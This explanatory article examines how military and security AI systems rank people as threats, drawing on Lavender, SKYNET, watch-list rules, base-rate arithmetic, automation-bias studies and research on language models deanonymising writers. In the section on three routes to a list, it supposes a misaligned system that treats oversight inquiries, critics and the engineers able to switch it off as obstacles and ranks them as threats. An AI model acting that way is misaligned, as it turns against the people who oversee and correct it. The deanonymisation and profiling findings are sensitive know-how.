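# Could a military AI list a country's lawmakers, academics and its own developers as threats?

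## What does it mean for a defence AI to treat critics as threats?

Armed forces and security agencies face more possible dangers than their staff can investigate. They therefore rank possible threats, a practice called threat prioritisation, so that limited attention or force goes first to the ones they judge most serious. Software now does some of this ranking, and some systems rank people.

Suppose a defence ministry builds a system of this kind to rank dangers to the country, and it returns a list of names. Most are people the ministry expected, such as suspected spies and people with links to armed groups. But the list also ranks three other people highly: a lawmaker on the committee that oversees the military, an academic who has published criticism of the military's operations, and one of the engineers who built the system. None of the three has broken the law or planned violence.

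The scenario is hypothetical. There is no public record of a single military AI system that ranks people at home and puts the state's own overseers, critics and engineers near the top, though parts of this have happened separately. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic programme, CONUS Intel, that monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that it had some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Turkey's armed forces scored their own officers for disloyalty after the 2016 coup attempt. Sternstein's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would use computers to screen the academics it funds for ties to foreign adversaries, because an inspector general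 had found that two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards. That screening has a lawful purpose. The closest case involving developers concerns a company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk after the two clashed over limits on military use of its AI (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Scores, thresholds and lists

A threat score is a number showing how dangerous a system judges a person to be. The Intercept's *48 Questions the FBI Uses* (2017) described a questionnaire and algorithm from the bureau's counterterrorism division for scoring terrorism suspects. The defence lawyers its reporters interviewed had not known that it existed. Somebody has to decide what adds points to a score, even though the result looks like a measurement. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, made this point about the threat scores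 that some police forces use, saying the algorithm will only reflect "its creators' understanding of the world".

The threshold is the score above which officials list a person or act against them. If officials lower it, more people go on the list, even though nobody has done anything new.

A watch list is a list of people whom an agency monitors, screens or questions. The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the main American one. Reason's *Minority report* (2026) puts it at hundreds of thousands of people, most of them foreign, with fewer than 10,000 Americans at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Under the FBI's rules, as summarised in Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*, an agency must nominate each person, the case must meet a standard of reasonable suspicion, and nobody may be listed solely for beliefs or activities that the First Amendment protects.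 A protected belief could still count alongside other grounds. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that the screening centre's own reviews seem mainly to confirm that agencies followed the procedure, and do less to check whether the underlying information is right.

A target list is a list of people the state plans to act against, by anything from dismissal or arrest to lethal force. A list of officials a minister plans to sack is a target list, even though the phrase suggests air strikes.

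Two similar terms describe the people on these lists. An internal threat is a person inside the country or its institutions whom the state treats, rightly or wrongly, as a danger to it. An insider threat is, more narrowly, a person with authorised access who may use it to harm the organisation. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. *Insider threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" and lists unauthorised disclosure alongside espionage and terrorism.

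The engineer on the imagined list easily fits these definitions, because engineers have access, can cause damage through carelessness, and might tell a journalist about a fault. The state could see an academic without access to secrets as an internal threat, but that academic would not be an insider threat. CISA's definition of a government insider covers a person with access to protected information that could damage national security if released. The lawmaker is an awkward case because members of a defence committee have this access in order to oversee the people who would be doing the scoring.

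The software would probably be a decision-support system, which makes recommendations while a human formally decides. According to Wolf in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, these systems differ from autonomous weapons in that they may propose a person as a target but leave the ultimate decision to a human operator. David Cattler, who ran the Pentagon's security-clearance agency until September 2025, took the same view of automated vetting, telling Sternstein that such tools are there to help human analysts assess context and intent.

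The value of human review depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make the review a formality. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes press investigations of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to these investigations, some analysts supported its recommendations with one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and others accepted them with none. The Israeli military says its analysts verify what such tools produce.

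### One list, four uses

The same ranked list of names, with the same score for the academic, can mean very different things depending on who receives it.

If the list is used for monitoring, a critic on it may face longer questioning at the border or a visit from an officer, and never learn why. Just Security calls a place on a watch list "near impossible to challenge". If the list is used for dismissal, she loses a grant, a post or a security clearance, but she will know that something has happened and may be able to appeal. A ministry cannot dismiss an elected lawmaker, but it may be able to withhold secret briefings, which would have much the same effect on a member of an oversight committee. If the list is used for detention, a detained lawmaker cannot vote or hold a hearing. Toh and Ayoub report that facial recognition errors have already contributed to the wrongful arrest and interrogation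 of Palestinians. If the list is used for killing, as Lavender's scores reportedly have been, a mistake cannot be corrected on appeal.

A threshold that is defensible for one of these uses can be reckless for another. An agency that only wants to monitor people may set it low because it would rather watch some harmless people than miss a dangerous one. If another office later uses the list to make arrests, it relies on that low threshold, probably without knowing how low it was.

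SKYNET, a US intelligence programme that searched phone records from Pakistan for terrorism suspects, marked a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his reporting regularly took him to regions with known terrorist activity. The government put him on a watch list, but the same flag could have led to his death if it had been used to choose targets for drone strikes. Toh and Ayoub write that the error raised questions about how far the United States relied on this kind of analysis to make those choices.

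### Three routes to the same names

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave an early illustration of the worry in a fictional story about Avinash Rah, an office worker angry about corruption and cyberattacks. He writes long posts urging people to take to the streets, then orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs to set off at the end of a speech in a public park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that the "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. When Rah calls this ridiculous, the officer replies that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

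In the report, 26 researchers offered the story as an illustration, not a forecast. They expected something like it because AI systems are cheap to run and easy to copy, so watching more people no longer takes proportionally more watchers. The Army's Vietnam-era programme had about one agent for every 67 files, but a state that can use software to read files is not limited by its number of agents.

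The story leaves open how Avinash ended up on the officer's screen. It could have happened in three ways, which call for different responses.

A defence AI may list critics as threats because a minister or commander asked it to, whether directly or in politer terms. Large language models make such an order easier to carry out. These AI systems are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and draw inferences from documents. Just Security points to studies in which they accurately inferred people's political ideology from writing that never stated it. Better testing offers no protection in this case, because the software is doing what its users want, and a more accurate system finds more critics. Responsibility lies with whoever gave the order and whoever carried it out, and the long-established remedies of refusal, inquiry and prosecution apply.

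A defence AI may also list critics without anyone asking it to, if the official definition of a threat has widened to include them. The American watch list has been widening for years, under presidents of both parties. An unnamed official told Klippenstein, in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*, that earlier administrations had added organised crime to the list alongside terrorism. The centre that keeps the list changed its name from Terrorist Screening Center to Threat Screening Center in the last weeks of Trump's first term, changed it back under Joe Biden, and has now changed it again.

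In September 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-7. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) presents it as a strategy against organised political violence, which is a legitimate thing for a government to fight. But the memorandum also ties that violence to a troublingly broad set of views. Reason quotes "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among them, along with "extremism on migration, race, and gender". On an unfriendly reading, many professors and some members of Congress could fall under one of those headings. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes a WIRED investigation into a new category of "anti-technology extremists". The investigation, based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from US agencies, sets the category against a background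 of attacks on chief executives, but also of protests against data centres and worry about jobs.

Whether AI is involved yet is less clear. In March 2026 the FBI asked companies about predictive software for the screening centre, and Reason took this as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist. The passage Reason quotes describes a narrower system, which would compare new data with existing records and predict where more relevant information might lie. The request also cites NSPM-7, although Reason thinks this probably refers to a 2017 directive with the same number.

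When the definition of a threat widens, responsibility is divided among many people. Different people drafted each change, perhaps years apart, and the analyst who applies the definition is following the rules. An audit that compares the system with its specification will find nothing wrong. Repairing the software won't help, so the remedy is to narrow the definition through a new order, a statute or a court ruling.

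The system may instead reach the list by its own reasoning, without such an order or a change in the rules. If told to protect the military's ability to act, it might infer that inquiries, published criticism and engineers who can switch it off are all obstacles, and rank the people involved as threats. That would be misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. SKYNET's mistake about the journalist was also a result nobody had requested, but it was much cruder, because the system matched travel patterns without reasoning about what journalists do. In a case of misalignment, the main questions are for the developers and for the officials who chose to deploy and trust the system. Technical work can help by finding the fault and retraining or withdrawing the system. Brundage and colleagues covered only deliberate misuse and left unintended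 harms of this sort to the field of AI safety.

However the names got onto the list, responsibility does not pass to the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in a submission on military AI that the people who use a system have the duty to obey the law and stay accountable for what they decide with its help. An officer who acts on a list that nobody requested is therefore responsible for that decision. In practice, the greater temptation may be to request a list of critics and later say that the computer came up with it. Only a record of the instructions, definitions and outputs would show that an official had asked for it.

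### Why these three people

Such records are of little use unless somebody can demand them, understand them and act on what they show, which is roughly the work of the three people on the imagined list.

Lawmakers control funding and can hold inquiries. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to write AI safeguards into law, have its audit office review how the Pentagon protects civil liberties when it uses AI, and specify which kinds of autonomous weapon should be prohibited. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, argues for attaching limits to the annual defence bill. But few members have much reason to use these powers. Toh and Ayoub note that Congress has little incentive to challenge the executive on national security and often lacks the information and expertise to do so. If oversight depends on a few interested members, frightening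 or discrediting them is enough to stop it.

Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, and Toh and Ayoub say that cuts of this kind have left lawmakers dependent on industry groups and on experts with a stake in the rules. Independent academics can fill part of this gap by testing official claims. One study that Just Security cites found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An official deciding how far to trust a ranked list of names would want to know that, but the company selling the system has little incentive to mention it.

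Developers can find faults and change the system, and sometimes nobody else can. Where a supplier keeps ownership of the key parts, the military may be unable to test them properly. Toh and Ayoub cite a September 2025 Army memo that found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The memo traced them to the system's black-box nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could see or do. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. With a ranking system, the engineer may be the only person able to explain why a particular name is on the list. If the ministry revokes the engineer's access because the system gave them a high score, it loses the person best placed to tell it whether the score was a mistake.

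## How does software turn data about people into a ranked list of threats?

Explaining why a particular name is on the list requires tracing a chain of choices, some made by people and others automated. Militaries keep most of these systems secret, and the details vary, but what is publicly known about them fits roughly the same eight stages.

| Stage | What people decide | What the software does |
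|---|---|---|
| Defining a threat | What counts as a threat | Usually nothing, although a language model may have to interpret the wording |
| Gathering records | Whose records to collect, and which kinds | Collects the records and matches them to people |
| Learning from examples | Which known people to use as examples | Works out what the examples have in common |
| Scoring | Usually nothing | Gives each person a number |
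| Setting a threshold | How high a score puts someone on the list | Shows how many names each threshold would produce |
| Ranking | How many names the staff can deal with | Puts the names in order |
| Human review | What the reviewer must check, and for how long | Selects what the reviewer sees |
| Action | What happens to the person | May track the person or alert an officer |

In the learning stage, staff give the software the records of people they already regard as threats. The software looks for traits that are more common in those records than in everyone else's, gives each trait a weight, and uses the weights to score the rest of the population. If the people in those records changed phones more often than others, the software will count frequent phone changes towards a person's score, even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

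Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, relies on a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The software gets one group of people labelled "militant" and a much larger unlabelled group. The larger group contains both ordinary residents and any undiscovered militants, so the software has no confirmed examples of harmless people to learn from. A high score means that a person's records resemble those of people whom somebody had already labelled as militants, so mistakes in choosing that group affect everyone else's scores.

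### Lavender

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets.

By their account, it began when the army changed its definition of a "human target". In earlier wars the term had covered only senior militants, a few dozen people in all, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Officers could not compile a list that long by hand, so the army turned to software.

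Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The officers did not list the traits it used. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples of traits, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Changing phones is a weak sign of militancy in a war zone because, as one of the magazine's sources pointed out, Palestinians change phones all the time in war and sometimes give them to relatives.

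A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry among its examples of operatives. The software therefore learned to treat some civilian officials' phone habits as signs of militancy. According to the officers, it sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who merely shared a name and nickname with a militant.

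Officers set the threshold and changed it. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that they were under constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that the number changed constantly because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

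About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the system had marked by mistake. Another program then alerted officers when the target came home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night with the family inside. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

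If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The true figure may well have been higher, because a lower threshold adds people who resemble the examples less closely. The magazine also describes the sample as a check of "affiliation with Hamas", a looser standard than membership of its military wing. B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

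The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

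The denial of any predictive system is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch points to a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which rated people by their suspected links to militants. According to +972 Magazine, he said in his lecture: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the final decisions. This evidence doesn't show how officers used the scores in late 2023. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used its tools, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. On the evidence available, RUSI thought the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

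### Why most names on a domestic list would be wrong

Lavender was used to find militants, who were fairly common in Gaza. If 90% of the 37,000 people on its list really were militants, they made up about one in every 70 residents. Real threats are far rarer among the citizens a ministry scores, and their share of the population, called the base rate, strongly affects how much of the list is right.

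Take a population of 1,000,000 people that includes 100 real threats. Suppose that a system catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It lists 90 real threats, and it also lists 9,999 innocent people, because 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the names are right. The general formula is:

share of the list that is right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

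Here b is the base rate, h is the share of real threats that the system catches, and f is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, most of the people on the list are innocent unless f is even smaller.

The company selling this system could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, since it classifies 989,991 of the million people correctly. Even the 99.9% accuracy that the police officer boasts of in Brundage and colleagues' story would not be enough to protect Avinash. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would list about 1,000 innocent people and at most 100 real threats.

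SKYNET's search of Pakistani phone records shows the same problem with real figures. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides of a June 2012 National Security Agency (NSA) presentation that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA wanted to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders by looking for phones that moved and made calls the way couriers' phones did. It had about 55 million phones to search and only seven known courier phones to learn from.

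To test the program, analysts hid one of the seven courier phones, trained the program on the other six and a large random set of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people, and repeated the test for each courier phone. When they set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Adding more examples, taken from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", cut this rate to 0.008%.

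These rates are low, but 0.18% of 55 million phones is 99,000, and 0.008% is still 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the improved program would have found 50 of them along with 4,400 innocent people, so about 1% of the people on its list would have been couriers. The test was also very small, so missing half of the couriers meant missing three or four phones.

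The share of flagged names that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that the system is meant to find. If the reported figures for Lavender are right, it wrongly flagged about 0.16% of the people in Gaza who were not militants, close to SKYNET's first result of 0.18%. That error rate made one name in ten wrong in Gaza, but it would have made nearly all of them wrong in Pakistan, where the base rate was far lower.

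The NSA's analysts reasonably responded to this by looking only at the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while the analysts estimated that 500 phones picked at random would have included fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. But the other 479 phones had no such confirmation, and being under surveillance does not prove that someone is a courier.

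The journalist SKYNET flagged was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone probably had the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide shows his photograph and watch-list number, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, told The Intercept (2015) that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

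The documents suggest that Zaidan's al-Qaeda label did not come from SKYNET. The Intercept noted that his watch-list number implies the government already had a file on him before the program scored his phone. The presentation gives no evidence for the label and uses him as an example of what the program can do. If the label was wrong, as Zaidan maintains, the analysts were treating an earlier mistake as proof that the software worked.

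A list can still be useful when 99% of the people on it are not threats. In the example of a million people, a person on the list is about 90 times as likely to be a real threat as a person picked at random. The list could therefore be a sensible starting point for a careful investigation, though not grounds for arrest.

### What language models change

SKYNET worked with phone records, which are neat tables of times and places. Lawmakers and academics are better known for speeches, articles and posts, which until recently people had to read. Large language models can read them at scale, and they also make the learning stage optional. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that profiling people used to require experts and large amounts of training data, while a language model needs only a simple instruction. An official could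 describe a threat in one sentence and let the model decide who fits it. With Lavender, an investigator could at least ask which people the army had used as examples, but a language model can make its list without any.

Writing under a pseudonym offers less protection than it used to. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It correctly named 226 (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly declined to guess in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. When they tried partly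 redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent identified nine, although the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

Newer models can sometimes identify the author of an anonymous text from that text alone, without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' identities had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

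How well a model can identify who wrote a text depends on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, correctly named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. An academic with a long publication record who criticises the army under a pseudonym is therefore much easier to identify than a conscript who has published nothing.

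Lee and colleagues tested how well language models infer political views from writing about other subjects. They used posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in either a Republican or a Democratic forum. They measured success with the F1 score, which accounts for both wrong labels and missed cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when given each person's non-political posts. It scored 0.606, not much better than guessing, when given only a person's comments from one non-political Reddit forum.

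GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. But the task was fairly easy, because everybody in the study supported one of two parties and the Reddit users were active partisans. A system with these error rates would assign many people to the wrong side, and a person's party is not evidence of whether they are dangerous.

Language models might escape the base-rate problem by answering only when they are very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one of their methods could find at least 9% of the identifiable people, with 90% of its answers correct. By the formula above, the method could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested it on only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate, and they offer their broader conclusion as a conjecture.

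An agency also can't rely on every model's stated confidence to show when an answer is a guess. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was the least accurate of the five they tested on the conference reviews, at about 5%, but reported the highest average confidence. A researcher can check who wrote a review, but no record can confirm whether an academic is a threat to the country.

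### How much a human reviewer catches

The Israeli military defends Lavender on the grounds that analysts check each name, and a ministry with a list of domestic threats would probably make the same argument. Experiments on automation bias suggest that such checks can fail badly, though the results are more encouraging in military studies than in medical ones.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system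 was simulated and made more errors than a hospital would be likely to tolerate, so the figures do not show how often this happens in practice. But the order of events closely resembles what +972 Magazine's sources describe, in which officers checked Lavender's work at first, found it mostly right, and stopped checking.

Other medical studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, incorrect AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly help.

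Soldiers seem to be more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. In the researchers' account of what appears to be the same work, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, although giving them more detail closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

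An experiment at West Point, the US military academy, supports the same conclusion. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), participants identified a target, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

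These results count against the idea that officers will automatically believe a computer's output, but they are less reassuring about a list of critics. The West Point participants formed their own view before they saw the machine's output, whereas a reviewer with a ranked list sees the output first. The Israeli participants were most suspicious when many civilians might die, and putting a professor on a watch list does not feel like a decision with those stakes. Agreeing with the list may also take less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

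Institutional pressure may matter more than psychology. If the account of Lavender is accurate, officers approved names in 20 seconds because their superiors had told them that this was enough, not because the software had misled them. Career incentives can have the same effect. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that a commander who trusts his own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the AI can argue that he used the best tool available. An officer takes a similar personal risk by clearing a critic with a high score, but very little by leaving the critic on the list.

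Even a diligent reviewer can only judge what the system shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander never considers them. A reviewer looking at the academic's file might see her score and the foreign contacts that raised it, but not the hundreds of colleagues with similar contacts whom nobody suspects.

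## Why would lawmakers, academics and developers rank high?

A system could process every record correctly and still rank the lawmaker, the academic and the engineer above a foreign spy, depending on what the ministry counts as a threat. A bad definition can do more damage than inaccurate software, because better software only applies it more consistently.

### Capability and intent

Military and security analysts commonly judge a threat by capability (what somebody could do) and intent (what they want to do). Commanders use these judgements to decide what to deal with first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016), a manual for the US armed forces, says risk assessment serves leaders "as they set priorities and allocate resources".

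A threat needs both capability and intent. Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but the United States does not treat it as a threat, because Britain has no wish to use them that way. A man who hates the government but has no weapons, money or followers is not much of a threat either. One simple way to score a threat is to multiply the two, so a zero for either gives a total of zero.

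Suppose that the ministry scores people like this, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 10:

threat score = power to disrupt × judged hostility

Power to disrupt is how much a person could delay, damage or stop the military's work. The table uses invented figures to compare two definitions of hostility.

| Person | Power to disrupt | Hostility, if it means unlawful intent to harm the country | Score | Hostility, if it means opposition to a defence programme | Score |
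|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agent | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| Senator | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 63 |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Professor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 32 |

If hostility means unlawful intent, only the foreign agent scores above zero. Changing the definition to opposition to a programme puts the senator first and the agent last, even though none of the four people has changed their behaviour and the software has made no calculation errors.

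With a 9 for power, the senator overtakes the agent once the hostility score reaches only 4, and a few sceptical questions at a hearing might be enough for that. The engineer also overtakes the agent at 4, and the professor does at 7. Democracies deliberately give lawmakers the power to stop military programmes, and under this formula that power raises their threat ranking.

Errors also affect powerful people's scores more, even when the definition is good. If the software gave everyone one point too many for hostility, the professor's score would rise by 4 and the senator's by 9.

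A ministry is more likely to write a vague phrase, such as "undermining military readiness", into a specification than "opposition to a defence programme". An analyst or a language model would then have to interpret the phrase. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who asks a language model which people in a dataset hold "unAmerican" views. The analyst has not defined the word, so the list would depend on how the model interpreted it.

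Even with a clear definition, the ministry has to measure hostility. A person's job gives a fair idea of their power, but nobody can observe their intentions directly, so the software has to use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for intentions. Common proxies for disloyalty include foreign contacts, access to secrets and disputes with superiors. Lawmakers, academics and engineers can accumulate all of these by doing their jobs properly.

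### Academics and foreign contacts

The Pentagon plans to screen the academics it funds for foreign ties, in response to a real failure in its checks. The inspector general found in May 2025 that the Pentagon had too few staff to check what researchers disclosed about their outside funding and jobs, Sternstein reported for C4ISRNet, a defence technology news site. About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. In January 2026, the Pentagon told its AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring".

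Under the current rules, an American researcher can't lose a grant just for writing a paper with a scientist in China. Officials have to look at who funds and employs the researcher. AI tools have already had trouble with distinctions of this kind. A Republican-led House committee used AI to help produce a report alleging that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives told Sternstein that the report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also listed a paper by an author linked to the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded, because the paper mentioned other work that the US military had paid for. The committee declined to comment. Nobody has published a full check of the 1,400 papers,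 so it is unclear whether such mistakes are rare.

Human investigators have made similar mistakes. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors brought 77 cases, about 30% of them involving academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. In many of these cases, the rules had not required disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. According to Sternstein, prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against the ethnic Chinese scientists they had accused of fraud. But some suspicions were justified. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

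Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames many of these errors on investigators who used co-authorship, affiliation or nationality as proxies. He says they mistook a shared byline for shared access to data, and past ties for current ones. He expects AI systems trained on citation and affiliation records to make the same assumptions. The association's members receive the grants, so they have an interest in lighter screening. But Jeffrey Stoff, who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst and wants tighter safeguards, also says people need to check the software's work, because he worries it will miss harmful ties that aren't recorded in machine-readable form.

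The Pentagon has not suggested that it will count criticism of the military against anyone under the plan. But when Sternstein asked about the new tools, it replied that it does not normally reveal the "criteria and weighting" it uses in threat assessments. An academic who criticised the military and then lost a grant would therefore find it hard to learn whether the criticism had contributed.

A critic could also score highly without the software reading any of the criticism. An academic who studies civilian deaths in foreign wars needs to talk to people in those countries and may travel there. If foreign contacts add to a score, they will probably score higher than a colleague who studies military pensions. The NSA's search of Pakistani phone records flagged Al Jazeera's bureau chief for much the same reason.

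### Engineers with access and a grievance

Governments run insider-threat programmes because someone with a legitimate password can steal or destroy things that a foreign agency might need years to reach. A software engineer who maintains a military system may be able to copy its data, alter its outputs or shut it down. Governments can reasonably check who has this access and watch for unusual use.

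These programmes commonly treat a grievance as a warning that someone with the access to do harm may also intend it. Some employees who stole secrets or sabotaged systems had fallen out with their employers first.

An engineer who thinks a targeting system is unsafe may complain to a manager, refuse to approve a test and collect evidence of the fault. In the records, this can look like a resentful employee preparing to leak or sabotage something. A careful saboteur has good reason not to complain, so a system that weights complaints heavily could rate the honest engineer as the greater threat.

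The Pentagon is automating more of this work. It has been developing a single platform that combines insider-threat data, continuous-vetting alerts and analysis of personnel records, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks, also wants to use AI for what a speaker quoted by Defense One (2026) called "little tiny decisions". A senior analyst would receive a package of evidence and reach the final conclusion.

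The analyst's conclusion could still rest on many small decisions that nobody had checked. If 20 decisions each had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 36%. Some of the mistakes might not matter, but the analyst would need to know which decisions to question.

The Pentagon has also explored using AI to judge whether people are trustworthy. Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes declassified slides and earlier official statements about tools that analyse text, voices and faces. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told her that the approach lacks scientific support and would compound errors. The DCSA told her that its current research on modernising the polygraph did not use language models or analyse voices and facial expressions, but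 that it would keep watching these technologies in case they become useful. The agency did not address the slides' other models, which were meant to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in what people say and write.

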